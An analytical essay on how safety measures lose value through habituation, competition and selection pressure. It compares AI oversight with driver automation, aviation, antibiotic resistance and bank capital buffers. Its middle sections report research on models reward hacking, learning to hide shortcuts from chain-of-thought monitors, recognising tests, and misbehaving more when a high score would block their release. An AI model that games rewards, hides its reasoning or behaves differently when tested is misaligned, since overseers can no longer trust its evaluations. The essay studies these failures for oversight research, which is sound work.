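Inattention can have causes other than a clean record. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later month-long study with the same Volvo system. Some drivers did other things at the wheel more often as they grew comfortable, but others were distracted from the beginning. According to Malay Mail (2024), the 29 volunteers were distracted 30% of the time. In a companion study, many drivers using Tesla's Autopilot learned the timing of its attention reminders. They answered in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, much as Bainbridge's operators might fill in a log without reading the dials.

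*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* found no change over six to eight weeks in how often people switched the automation on. This is compatible with the IIHS results, because people can use a system just as often while watching it less. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners described growing complacent with Autopilot, and one described driving 44 miles without looking up. The researchers found no such complacency with FSD Beta, a test version of a more ambitious system, perhaps because its mistakes kept drivers alert. None of these results shows how many crashes the inattention caused, so we can't tell from them how much of the systems' safety benefit it cancelled.

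### Fewer approvals or better-aimed ones?

Programmers now supervise AI agents that write code and run commands on their computers. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission for each action unless the user turned the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

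Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic took this as a sign of active monitoring, in which people stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise, because somebody who reads 200 routine requests may have little attention left for an important one.

But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that oversight is as good as before. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so a user who no longer approves each step has to interrupt more often to keep the same control. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

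A better test is whether people catch a dangerous action when one appears. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People caught six of the commands it let through, so adding human review would have raised the total to only 89.6%.

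Programmers working on their own projects might do better than the testers, who had nothing to lose. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were the same at the beginning. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests, but that alone proves little because most requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they may be saving their attention for decisions that need their judgement, although someone can also reject a plan for reasons of taste.

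So approving every action seems to have been poor oversight even before people stopped doing it. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for many users, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The new default probably makes most sessions safer, but it again raises Bainbridge's question of who will notice when the alarm is broken, because a user who sees few requests will have little practice at judging them.

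People can also catch mistakes when they review finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people who had each done at least ten. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. In January 2025, the reviewers approved agents' code less often than code by humans in the same projects (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved it about 10 percentage points more often, so they had not become lenient in general.

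Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust, because the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But code that is ready to approve needs fewer comments, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the passage of time, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved. The researchers could not rule that out, though, because they had no direct measure of the code's quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the same rise in approvals and tried to detect falling effort in the wording of comments, but half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which left little to analyse. Counting the bugs that reviewers missed would be more informative than either method.

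### When the AI writes the first draft

Reviewers can also miss what an AI system has left out. Before a company sells a robot, safety engineers list the ways it could hurt someone. Siddique imagines a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI-drafted list might cover mechanical failures and collisions but omit the ways a person with dementia could misunderstand the robot. An engineer who starts from that draft will check the collisions carefully but may never think about dementia.

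Siddique describes four ways in which the draft could narrow the review, and gives each an illustrative number for how much of the engineer's ability to find missing hazards would remain:

- The draft sets the categories in which the engineer thinks (80% remains).
- Checking what is on the page uses up time for exploring what is not (30%).
- Engineers doubt a hazard that the AI did not mention, and drop some of the ones they find (70%).
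- Managers see how fast the draft appeared and shorten the schedule (60%).

Multiplied together, these leave about 10%. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The engineer would normally find 85% of those the AI missed, but now finds only about 8.6% of them. The total is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The engineer and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. For the draft to do no harm under these assumptions, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself. (Siddique gives 74%, but the formula in the paper produces the higher figure.)

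Nobody has measured any of the four numbers in safety engineering, so the 68% is not a finding. The formula is more useful for working out when an AI draft helps. With the same 85% and 65%, a draft improves the result as long as the engineer keeps at least 67% of the usual ability to spot what is missing, which an experiment could test. Siddique cites related evidence from another profession, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

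In this model, if the engineer makes a list before asking the AI for gaps, the AI's draft cannot shape the engineer's thinking, and Siddique's illustrative total rises to 90%. The shortened schedule is harder to avoid because a thinner analysis looks just as complete on paper, so managers see no reason to restore the time and may cut it again.

### Why developers loosened their promises

Whole companies might relax in the same way. In Minsky's theory, good years convince lenders that they have been too strict. AI developers have no long record of profits and losses to reassure them, but several have published frameworks for what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary. Companies are free to loosen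 voluntary promises, so if a clean record does make them relax, it should be easy to see in their frameworks.

Some companies did loosen their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and would announce any change it made. Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that tests for dangerous abilities were often inconclusive.

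Other changes made the frameworks stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for. Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Minsky's pattern fits these events poorly. If a quiet record were the main cause, companies should have loosened their promises because they had come to think their systems were safe. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause while warning that AI was becoming more dangerous. Both companies cited competition, and Anthropic also cited politics. The call by Anthropic's chief executive in September for slower development also fits a company that fears its rivals better than one that has stopped worrying.

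Stated reasons are weak evidence, however, because no company would announce that it had grown complacent. The competition explanation also overlaps with Minsky's theory, in which careful lenders copy bold ones that have prospered. A clean record may also have contributed, since it is hard to imagine a developer giving up a promise to pause in the month after an AI disaster, whatever its rivals were doing.

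The remaining possibility is that the companies had learned that a precaution was unnecessary. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's permission requests, it provided good evidence for such a decision by measuring how often the old precaution worked, comparing it with the replacement and publishing the numbers. Neither company offered similar evidence for the promises it weakened. Anthropic's complaint about unclear tests does reflect experience, but the difficulty of applying a rule doesn't show that the danger is small.

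### Why airlines keep practising for disasters

Commercial aviation has stayed careful through a long run of safety. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, no accident to a US passenger airliner killed more than one person for almost 16 years. Throughout that time, airline pilots kept returning to simulators to practise emergencies that most of them would never meet, such as an engine failing during take-off.

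They did so because regulations require it, whether or not anybody feels in danger. Bainbridge had recommended simulator practice because operators lose skills they rarely need. Nothing comparable requires programmers to prove that they can still spot a dangerous command from an AI agent.

Other institutions make it harder to ignore small failures. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. The reports give safety staff a record of near misses that might otherwise have counted as successes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the regulator and cannot write rules, so it has none to defend. Pilots also have a personal reason to care about safety because they are on the aircraft.

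Even so, vigilance in aviation has failed in ways that fit Bainbridge's argument. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, after the US regulator had left much of the aircraft's safety assessment to Boeing.

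The long run of safety ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. In records from October 2021 onwards, investigators found more than 15,000 times when aeroplanes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport, 85 of them dangerously close. The regulator had access to this information before the accident but had not moved the helicopter route.

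## Do AI tests and monitors lose value through use?

A safety test can lose value even if the people who run it stay careful, because training changes the AI system they are testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. If a safety test supplies part of the score, training favours safer behaviour, but also unsafe behaviour that the test misses. An antibiotic favours resistant bacteria in a similar way, by killing their competitors.

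The same can happen to a monitor, a program or person that watches an AI system's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show a monitor things that the answer alone would not. For example, a model asked to repair a program may write that it will make the checks pass without fixing the fault. AI researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the task.

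### When watching changes behaviour

Suppose a model works honestly 90% of the time and takes a shortcut the other 10%, and a monitor spots nine out of ten shortcuts. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points on average, because some problems are too hard. A shortcut always earns 1 point, but the developer deducts a point for each one the monitor spots. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by e to the power of its average score, then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 100%.

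| Rounds of training | Honest attempts | Shortcuts the monitor spots | Shortcuts it misses | All shortcuts, if there were no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 91.3% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 45.1% |
| 9 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |

After four rounds, the developer sees an 86% fall in shortcuts, but the actual fall is only from 10% of attempts to 8.7%. After nine rounds, the monitor finds almost nothing, although half of all attempts are shortcuts. Without the penalty, about 91% of attempts would be shortcuts by then.

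Monitoring alone puts no such pressure on the model. If the monitor's findings never affect the score, both kinds of shortcut earn 1 point and spread at the same rate, so the monitor still catches nine out of ten. Shortcuts become very common, but the developer can see this. In this example, training makes the monitor less effective only if its findings affect the score and the behaviour it misses scores higher than honest work. If the developer fixed the task so that a shortcut earned less than 0.5 points, even the shortcuts the monitor misses would disappear.

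Developers can easily go from watching a monitor's findings to selecting on them. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms has done so, although choosing one model from ten is much weaker selection than using the scores of millions of attempts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, point to a slower way this selection can happen. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into a test and then improve the model until it does well on that test, while misbehaviour that nobody catches never becomes a test.

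Rewards unrelated to safety can also put pressure on written reasoning. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* sorts rewards by whether they conflict with readable reasoning, and predicts that the conflicting ones will make a model harder to monitor. One example is a penalty for length, which a developer might add just to save computing time.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google encountered this problem when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety documents for Gemini 4 Argon. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 itself.

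During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These numbers measure different things. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, the 26% rise would bring that to 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. That fall of about 10% is far smaller than the 61% fall in words about shortcuts. The reasoning may have mentioned each shortcut less often, or the model may have stopped discussing shortcuts it considered but did not take. Anyone who judged the run by those words alone would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law,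 and a developer who relied on that monitor would also have let more shortcuts through.

When Google repeated the training in a similar form but hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty had made the model mention shortcuts less often. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, because the task rewarded shortcuts anyway and they might have spread just as fast without it. In the invented example, the penalty slowed their spread.

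The run also doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything. Some attempts happened to discuss shortcuts less and scored better, so training made such attempts more common. Google could still detect the unmentioned shortcuts by other means, which is how it counted them. By the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the monitor had lost much of its value but was still useful. How much more value it would have lost in a longer run is unknown. Other researchers have also found that models trained against a monitor can learn to satisfy it while still misbehaving.

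### When a model recognises a test

Tests can also lose value because models recognise them. A model that behaves well whenever it seems to be being tested may pass every test and still misbehave in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

Suppose a test gives a model the chance to attack somebody else's computer, and a developer's new model attacks less often than its old one. The new model may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognising the test. Say the old model attacks in 20% of the runs in which it doesn't recognise the test and in 2% of the runs in which it does. If it recognises the test in one run in ten, it will attack in 18.2% of all runs. If the new model recognises the test in six runs in ten and is otherwise identical, it will attack in 9.2%. That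 is about half the old rate, even though the new model is just as dangerous outside a test.

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are being tested. In research at OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3, one of the company's reasoning models, during training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. On tests of whether the model would misbehave, the share of attempts in which it wrote about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share stayed at zero on tests of ability. Metagaming, their broader term for any reasoning about how somebody might score or oversee the task, increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain this increase, because it also happened in a scenario where the length hardly changed.

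The tests of misbehaviour had not caused this change, since the model had not trained on them at that stage. Models trained to solve hard problems for a score may learn to think about the scorer because doing so is useful, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that large amounts of such training will favour the habit in any sufficiently capable model. If so, a developer could not preserve its safety tests just by using them less.

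One of their experiments suggests that the model wrote more about being evaluated when it had something to gain from doing badly. They told the model that it was taking a test and that a score above a certain level would stop its release. During training, it wrote more and more about being evaluated. When they reversed the rule, so that a score below that level would stop its release, there was no such increase.

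Later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects:

- In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.
- In an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In the scenario where a high score would stop the release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

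Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out two possible explanations for the apparent success in the log scenario. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may only have stopped writing down its thoughts about the scorer. They were still working on a way to tell these apart. If the second explanation is right, safety training has damaged one of the signals that would have revealed the problem.

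Metagaming seems to be rare outside tests. OpenAI confirmed it in roughly 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of sampled conversations between its own staff and Codex, its coding agent. These samples came from different models, so the rates are only roughly comparable with those for o3. But a test in which a model writes about the scorer in half of its attempts is probably not a good sample of how it behaves in actual use.

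### Can written reasoning stay readable?

If a model cannot control what it writes in its reasoning, it cannot easily keep a plan out of it, which OpenAI has offered as a reason for optimism. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks that combine an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models they were being monitored raised their control only slightly.

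This evidence concerns deliberate control, but selection can work without it. Bacteria have no control over their genes, and the model in Google's run may have had very little control over its reasoning. OpenAI similarly warns that low control does not guarantee readable reasoning, because direct training pressure could still make the reasoning less readable. The tests also measure the real concern only indirectly, since following an instruction about letters is different from hiding a harmful plan.

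Not every model scores low, either. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its reasoning than other current models, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist.

More recent results from OpenAI are less reassuring. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. OpenAI calls the problem an open research priority, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). The company has committed to putting no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its leading models. If it kept to that commitment with Astra, something other than such pressure made the monitor less useful, and using the monitor less would not have helped.

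*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* makes this more plausible. In that paper, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can become less informative even if nothing in training pushes against it. But they also found a way to push in the other direction. Their method gives the model an extra reward when its reasoning makes its answer more predictable:

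reward = ln(chance of this answer, given its own reasoning) − ln(average chance of this answer, given the reasoning from each of 16 attempts)

If an answer has an 80% chance after its own reasoning and a 20% chance on average across the 16 attempts, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the answer would have been just as likely after the reasoning from any other attempt, its own reasoning contains nothing specific to it and the reward is zero. Nobody has to label which answers are shortcuts, so a developer could use the method without knowing in advance what to look for.

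Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty scorer that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor read the model's reasoning, and the monitor's verdict counted towards the score. With this extra reward, the model took fewer shortcuts and its reasoning stayed more transparent than without it, even though using a monitor's verdict this way should make the monitor less effective.

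Anwar and colleagues prove mathematically that the method has a gap, because reasoning can predict an answer well without showing whether the answer is a shortcut. If the reasoning carries information I about the misbehaviour, beyond what the task reveals, a perfect monitor that reads the reasoning can improve its accuracy by at most √(2·I). If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points, and if I is zero, there is no gain. The extra reward increases the information that the reasoning carries about the answer, which will usually include information about misbehaviour but need not. The experiments also used small models and planted flaws, so it is not yet known whether the method works on a model like Astra.

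Developers can also avoid the pressure altogether. Dragan and Popa gave the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and OpenAI's commitment has the same purpose. The drawback is that a developer who reads about a planned shortcut cannot penalise the remark and has to fix the task instead. Fixing the task is often better, because it removes the reason for taking the shortcut whether or not the model mentions it.

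Whichever method developers choose, they need to measure whether it works. In July 2025, according to TNW, about forty researchers from rival companies and other institutions called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. They asked developers to test for it in a standard way, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI has since added such results to its documentation for several older models. It also released much of its test material in a post on its alignment blog so that other companies can do the same. This is the closest AI equivalent to laboratories that track resistance. OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* also found that monitors do better when researchers ask the model follow-up questions and let the monitor read the model's reasoning behind its replies, so developers may be able to recover some lost monitorability without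 changing the model.

### Where the comparison with bacteria fails

Antibiotics cannot work without favouring resistant bacteria, but AI developers can largely choose whether a monitor puts selection pressure on a model. They can use the monitor's reports to block dangerous actions or repair tasks without including those reports in the score used to train the model.

A developer that chooses not to train on a model's reasoning can still do so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such accident at the company. Together with Google's run, this suggests that a policy of leaving the reasoning alone depends on the engineering that carries it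 out. We also know only about the accidents that a developer noticed and disclosed.

Mistakes are easier to undo in AI than in medicine. A resistant strain can't be recalled once it has spread, and it may decline only slowly, if resistance carries a fitness cost. A developer who finds that silent shortcuts are increasing can go back to a copy of the model saved before the penalty, or train a new one. But once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, other people can keep using their copies. The developer also has to notice the problem first, which is harder if the main way of finding it was the monitor that has become unreliable.

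A developer can also keep a test secret. In one of Anwar and colleagues' coding tasks, the researchers gave the model two of the checks its program had to pass and held back a third to test whether the program worked in general. The third check never affected the score, so training could not favour programs for passing it. If they had kept changing the training until models passed the third check too, it would gradually have become part of how models were selected.

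Bacteria are easier to test in one respect, though, because they can't recognize a test and change their behavior in response. An AI model may do so, which is why developers have to compare what it does in tests with what it does in actual use, as OpenAI began to do with its samples of real traffic.

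## What slows the erosion, and how well does it work?

A developer that keeps a safety test out of training is rationing it, much as doctors ration a last-resort antibiotic, so that it stays useful longer. People can also tighten the rules in good times, limit the activity that a protection encourages, monitor the background condition directly, or charge users for the harm they cause others. Most of these remedies have more support from theory than from evidence that they work.

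### Rationing use

WHO sorted antibiotics into three groups in 2017, and *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (WHO, 2025) contains the latest edition of this classification. Access antibiotics are first or second choices that carry a relatively low risk of resistance. Watch antibiotics are more prone to resistance, so doctors should use them only for a limited number of conditions. Reserve antibiotics are a last resort for life-threatening infections that resist several other drugs.

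Rationing the invented drug from earlier would yield about 40% more treatments before half of the bacteria resisted it. At full use, resistance reached that level after about ten years. If doctors had used a quarter as much from the start, it would have taken about 56 years, and they would have given as many treatments as in 14 years of full use. The total is higher because the fitness cost of resistance has longer to act. Without a fitness cost, the total would be about nine years' worth of full use at either rate, and rationing would only spread the treatments out. That could still be useful, since doctors could save the drug for the patients who need it most while researchers looked for a replacement.

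Doctors ration antibiotics much less than WHO would like. A United Nations plan calls for 70% of antibiotic use to come from the Access group, but the share was only 52% in the 2022 data, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Shows Many Countries Overuse Antibiotics That Promote Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025). The 60 reporting countries and territories used 16.6 billion daily doses that year, according to CIDRAP's *WHO: Global data highlight overuse of broad-spectrum antibiotics*, so reaching the target would mean switching about 3 billion of those doses to Access antibiotics.

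These figures measure how closely doctors follow the scheme, not whether it slows resistance. The evidence on resistance is indirect and comes from places such as Tayside, where very deep cuts had modest effects. Rationing a new drug from the outset may work better.

AI developers could divide their safety tests in a similar way. They could train on some, use others to choose between versions of a model, and save the rest for a single check before release. Suppose a developer has ten versions that each misbehave 10% of the time, and runs each through the same 100 scenarios. By luck, the best-scoring version will typically misbehave in only five or six. A developer who trusted that score would think the version almost twice as safe as it is. A reserved test, run once on the chosen version, would on average show the true rate of about 10%.

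The reserved test keeps this advantage only if the developer doesn't keep adjusting and retesting the model until it passes. An outside body could prevent that by holding a large stock of tests and retiring each one after use. Secrecy would also keep the tests out of models' training data. But it would not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, as o3 increasingly did on tests it had never trained on. Secrecy would also make it harder for other researchers to check whether a test was any good.

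### Rules that tighten in good times

If calm leads banks to reduce their margins of safety, regulators can require larger ones while the calm lasts. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer for this purpose in 2010. National authorities can raise the buffer when credit is growing too fast and cut it in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

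Suppose a bank has 100 in loans and must hold capital of at least 10% of that. If the authority adds a buffer of 2%, the bank must either find another 2 of capital or shrink its loans to about 83. Either way, it would now take a loss of 12% to wipe out the owners, where before it would have taken 10%. (The real rules count risky loans more heavily than safe ones.)

The best evidence comes from Bedayo and Galán's *The Impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on Credit* (2024), which covers 170 banks in 25 European Union countries from late 2013 to the end of 2020. When authorities raised the buffer, only the banks with the least spare capital lent less, and the effect soon faded as they raised more capital. When authorities released it in the pandemic, lending growth at the banks with the least capital above their requirements rose by up to 0.65 percentage points for about nine months.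 Bedayo and Galán allowed for government spending and restrictions on dividends, but it is hard to separate the buffer's effect from that of other measures introduced in the same few months. In Hong Kong, Wong, Ho and colleagues also found, in *The Effects of COVID-19 Support Measures on Bank Lending*, that releasing the buffer helped banks short of capital to keep lending.

The buffer seems to soften a shock, but raising it hardly slowed lending, so there is little sign that it restrains a boom. It adds to banks' margin of safety without making them much more cautious. The pandemic was also an outside shock, so it did not test how the buffer would perform in the kind of crisis Minsky feared, one that grows out of a long credit boom.

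In a boom, authorities would have to raise the buffer when banks' recent records look best. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites a Bank of England estimate that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The Bank now aims for 2% in normal times, so in a similar boom it would have to add 1.5 to 3 percentage points while most bankers and borrowers saw no danger. It would also have to act early, because authorities announce increases up to 12 months ahead, although cuts take effect at once, according to the Bank for International Settlements' page *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*.

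Some authorities do act: RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* reports that the Czech National Bank raised its buffer by a quarter of a percentage point because of strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warren Urges Fed to Activate Countercyclical Capital Buffer* describes a 2025 letter in which Elizabeth Warren asked the US Federal Reserve why it had not voted on the buffer in five years. The Fed's test is whether vulnerabilities are "meaningfully above normal", which leaves much to judgement.

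Institutions seem to make a difference. Edge and Liang (2020) studied the committees that many countries set up to monitor financial stability. They found that a country was more likely to use the countercyclical capital buffer if its committee or finance ministry could set it directly, but that governments had created most of the committees for symbolic political reasons. The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), adds that countries were more likely to raise the buffer if their committees had tools of their own and procedures for voting. Governments that worry more about booms may both create strong committees and raise buffers, so the committees may not fully explain the difference.

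Many authorities have partly avoided the problem by requiring a buffer in normal times instead of waiting for a boom. By November 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted or were introducing such a buffer, set between 0.5% and 2%. They can release it after an unpredictable shock, as the Bank of England did after Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union and again in the pandemic.

An AI developer could similarly decide in advance to check more as its systems spread. For example, it could double the number of outputs that people review each time its user base grows tenfold, even if there had been no problems. It could also keep spare safety staff and computing power for emergencies, even in quiet periods. But a voluntary rule would be easy to drop, as Anthropic's promise to pause was, and competition would make dropping it most tempting when development was fastest.

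### Limits alongside protection

A speed limit restricts how much of a seat belt's benefit drivers can lose by going faster. In the earlier example, a device would have cut deaths from 120 to 80 if people had driven as before, but a 50% rise in crashes cancelled the whole benefit. If a well-enforced speed limit had held the rise to 5%, there would have been 63 deaths inside cars and 21 outside, or 84 in total, and the offset would have fallen from 100% to 10%.

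A limit works less well if people can take the extra risk in some other way. The Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes were less attentive, which a speed limit does not prevent. No study seems to have compared how much riskier behavior offsets a safety device's benefit under strict and loose speed limits, so the case for combining the device with a strict limit rests on the expected mechanism rather than direct evidence. The case is still fairly strong, because slower driving makes crashes less severe whether or not drivers take more risks because they are wearing seat belts.

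For AI, the case for limiting capability comes from models such as the single-developer one, in which extra safety work could lower the chance of survival until capability reached a limit. A limit is therefore most useful to safety work when safety work alone would do the most harm, which is when a developer has been holding back and is about to stop holding back.

The limit could apply to who may use a system as well as to how capable it is. In the earlier example, safeguards stopped 99% of harmful attempts, but total harm stayed the same if general release led to 100 times as many attempts. If the developer released the model in stages, and attempts grew only tenfold in the first stage, total harm would fall to a tenth. The developer could then count the attacks that got through before admitting more users. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is a limit of this type, since only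 approved organisations get the version with fewer safeguards. But unlike drivers, who do not set their own speed limits, Anthropic chose this limit and can change it.

### Watching the condition instead of counting accidents

Regulators can watch for erosion before accidents happen by measuring the condition that keeps a practice safe. For antibiotics, this means testing bacteria for resistance. WHO's latest surveillance report estimates resistance for 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug, but it follows trends since 2018 for only 16 of them. For the other 77, doctors can see the level of resistance but not how fast it is growing, which they need to know to act early. In finance, Danielsson and colleagues propose treating unusually low volatility as a warning sign.

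When the condition is human attention, measuring it may also help restore it. Airport screeners hardly ever see a bomb, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Most airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it, and the airport records the result. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below the standard must take more training.

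Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search screens full of letters for a T or an O, which rarely appeared. In one experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets with feedback raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, which cut misses by about a quarter. False alarms did not rise significantly.

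But the improvement was narrow. In another experiment, where every planted target was the same letter, students became no better at finding the other target letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but didn't examine more of the screen before giving up. If screeners respond in the same way, planting knives will help them find knives but may do little to help them find an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

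Other studies found that showing people more targets also increased false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried for making people better at finding rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. Chen and Howe compared one reader who saw many planted targets with two readers who saw none, for the same total work. The planted targets led people to report more real targets but also more false ones, and their ability to tell the two apart was about the same. The experiment had only 14 initial readers, none of them radiologists.

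Professional screeners may benefit more. In a later study by Wolfe's group, airport screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. Their detection improved in that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over when weapons became rare again. Chen and Howe report that the screeners also became better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, but that the effect of such a burst usually wears off within a few dozen images, which is a reason to plant threats continually.

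Planted threats measure attention well only if they look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examined images of planted threats from a large European airport. Roughly one image in six looked artificial. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The odd angles made threats easier to spot, but without them the screeners' miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

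That is reassuring about the images, but it doesn't prove screeners catch 88% of real weapons. *Individual differences* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different settings, but an airport would be unwise to rely on its planted-image scores alone.

Software could do the same for people who supervise AI agents by occasionally inserting a dangerous command and blocking it if they approve. Anthropic's test with paid programmers did this once per session. Doing it regularly, with immediate feedback, would show whether attention was declining and might also improve it. The planted commands would have to vary widely, because Becker and colleagues' students learned little about the letter they had not practised on.

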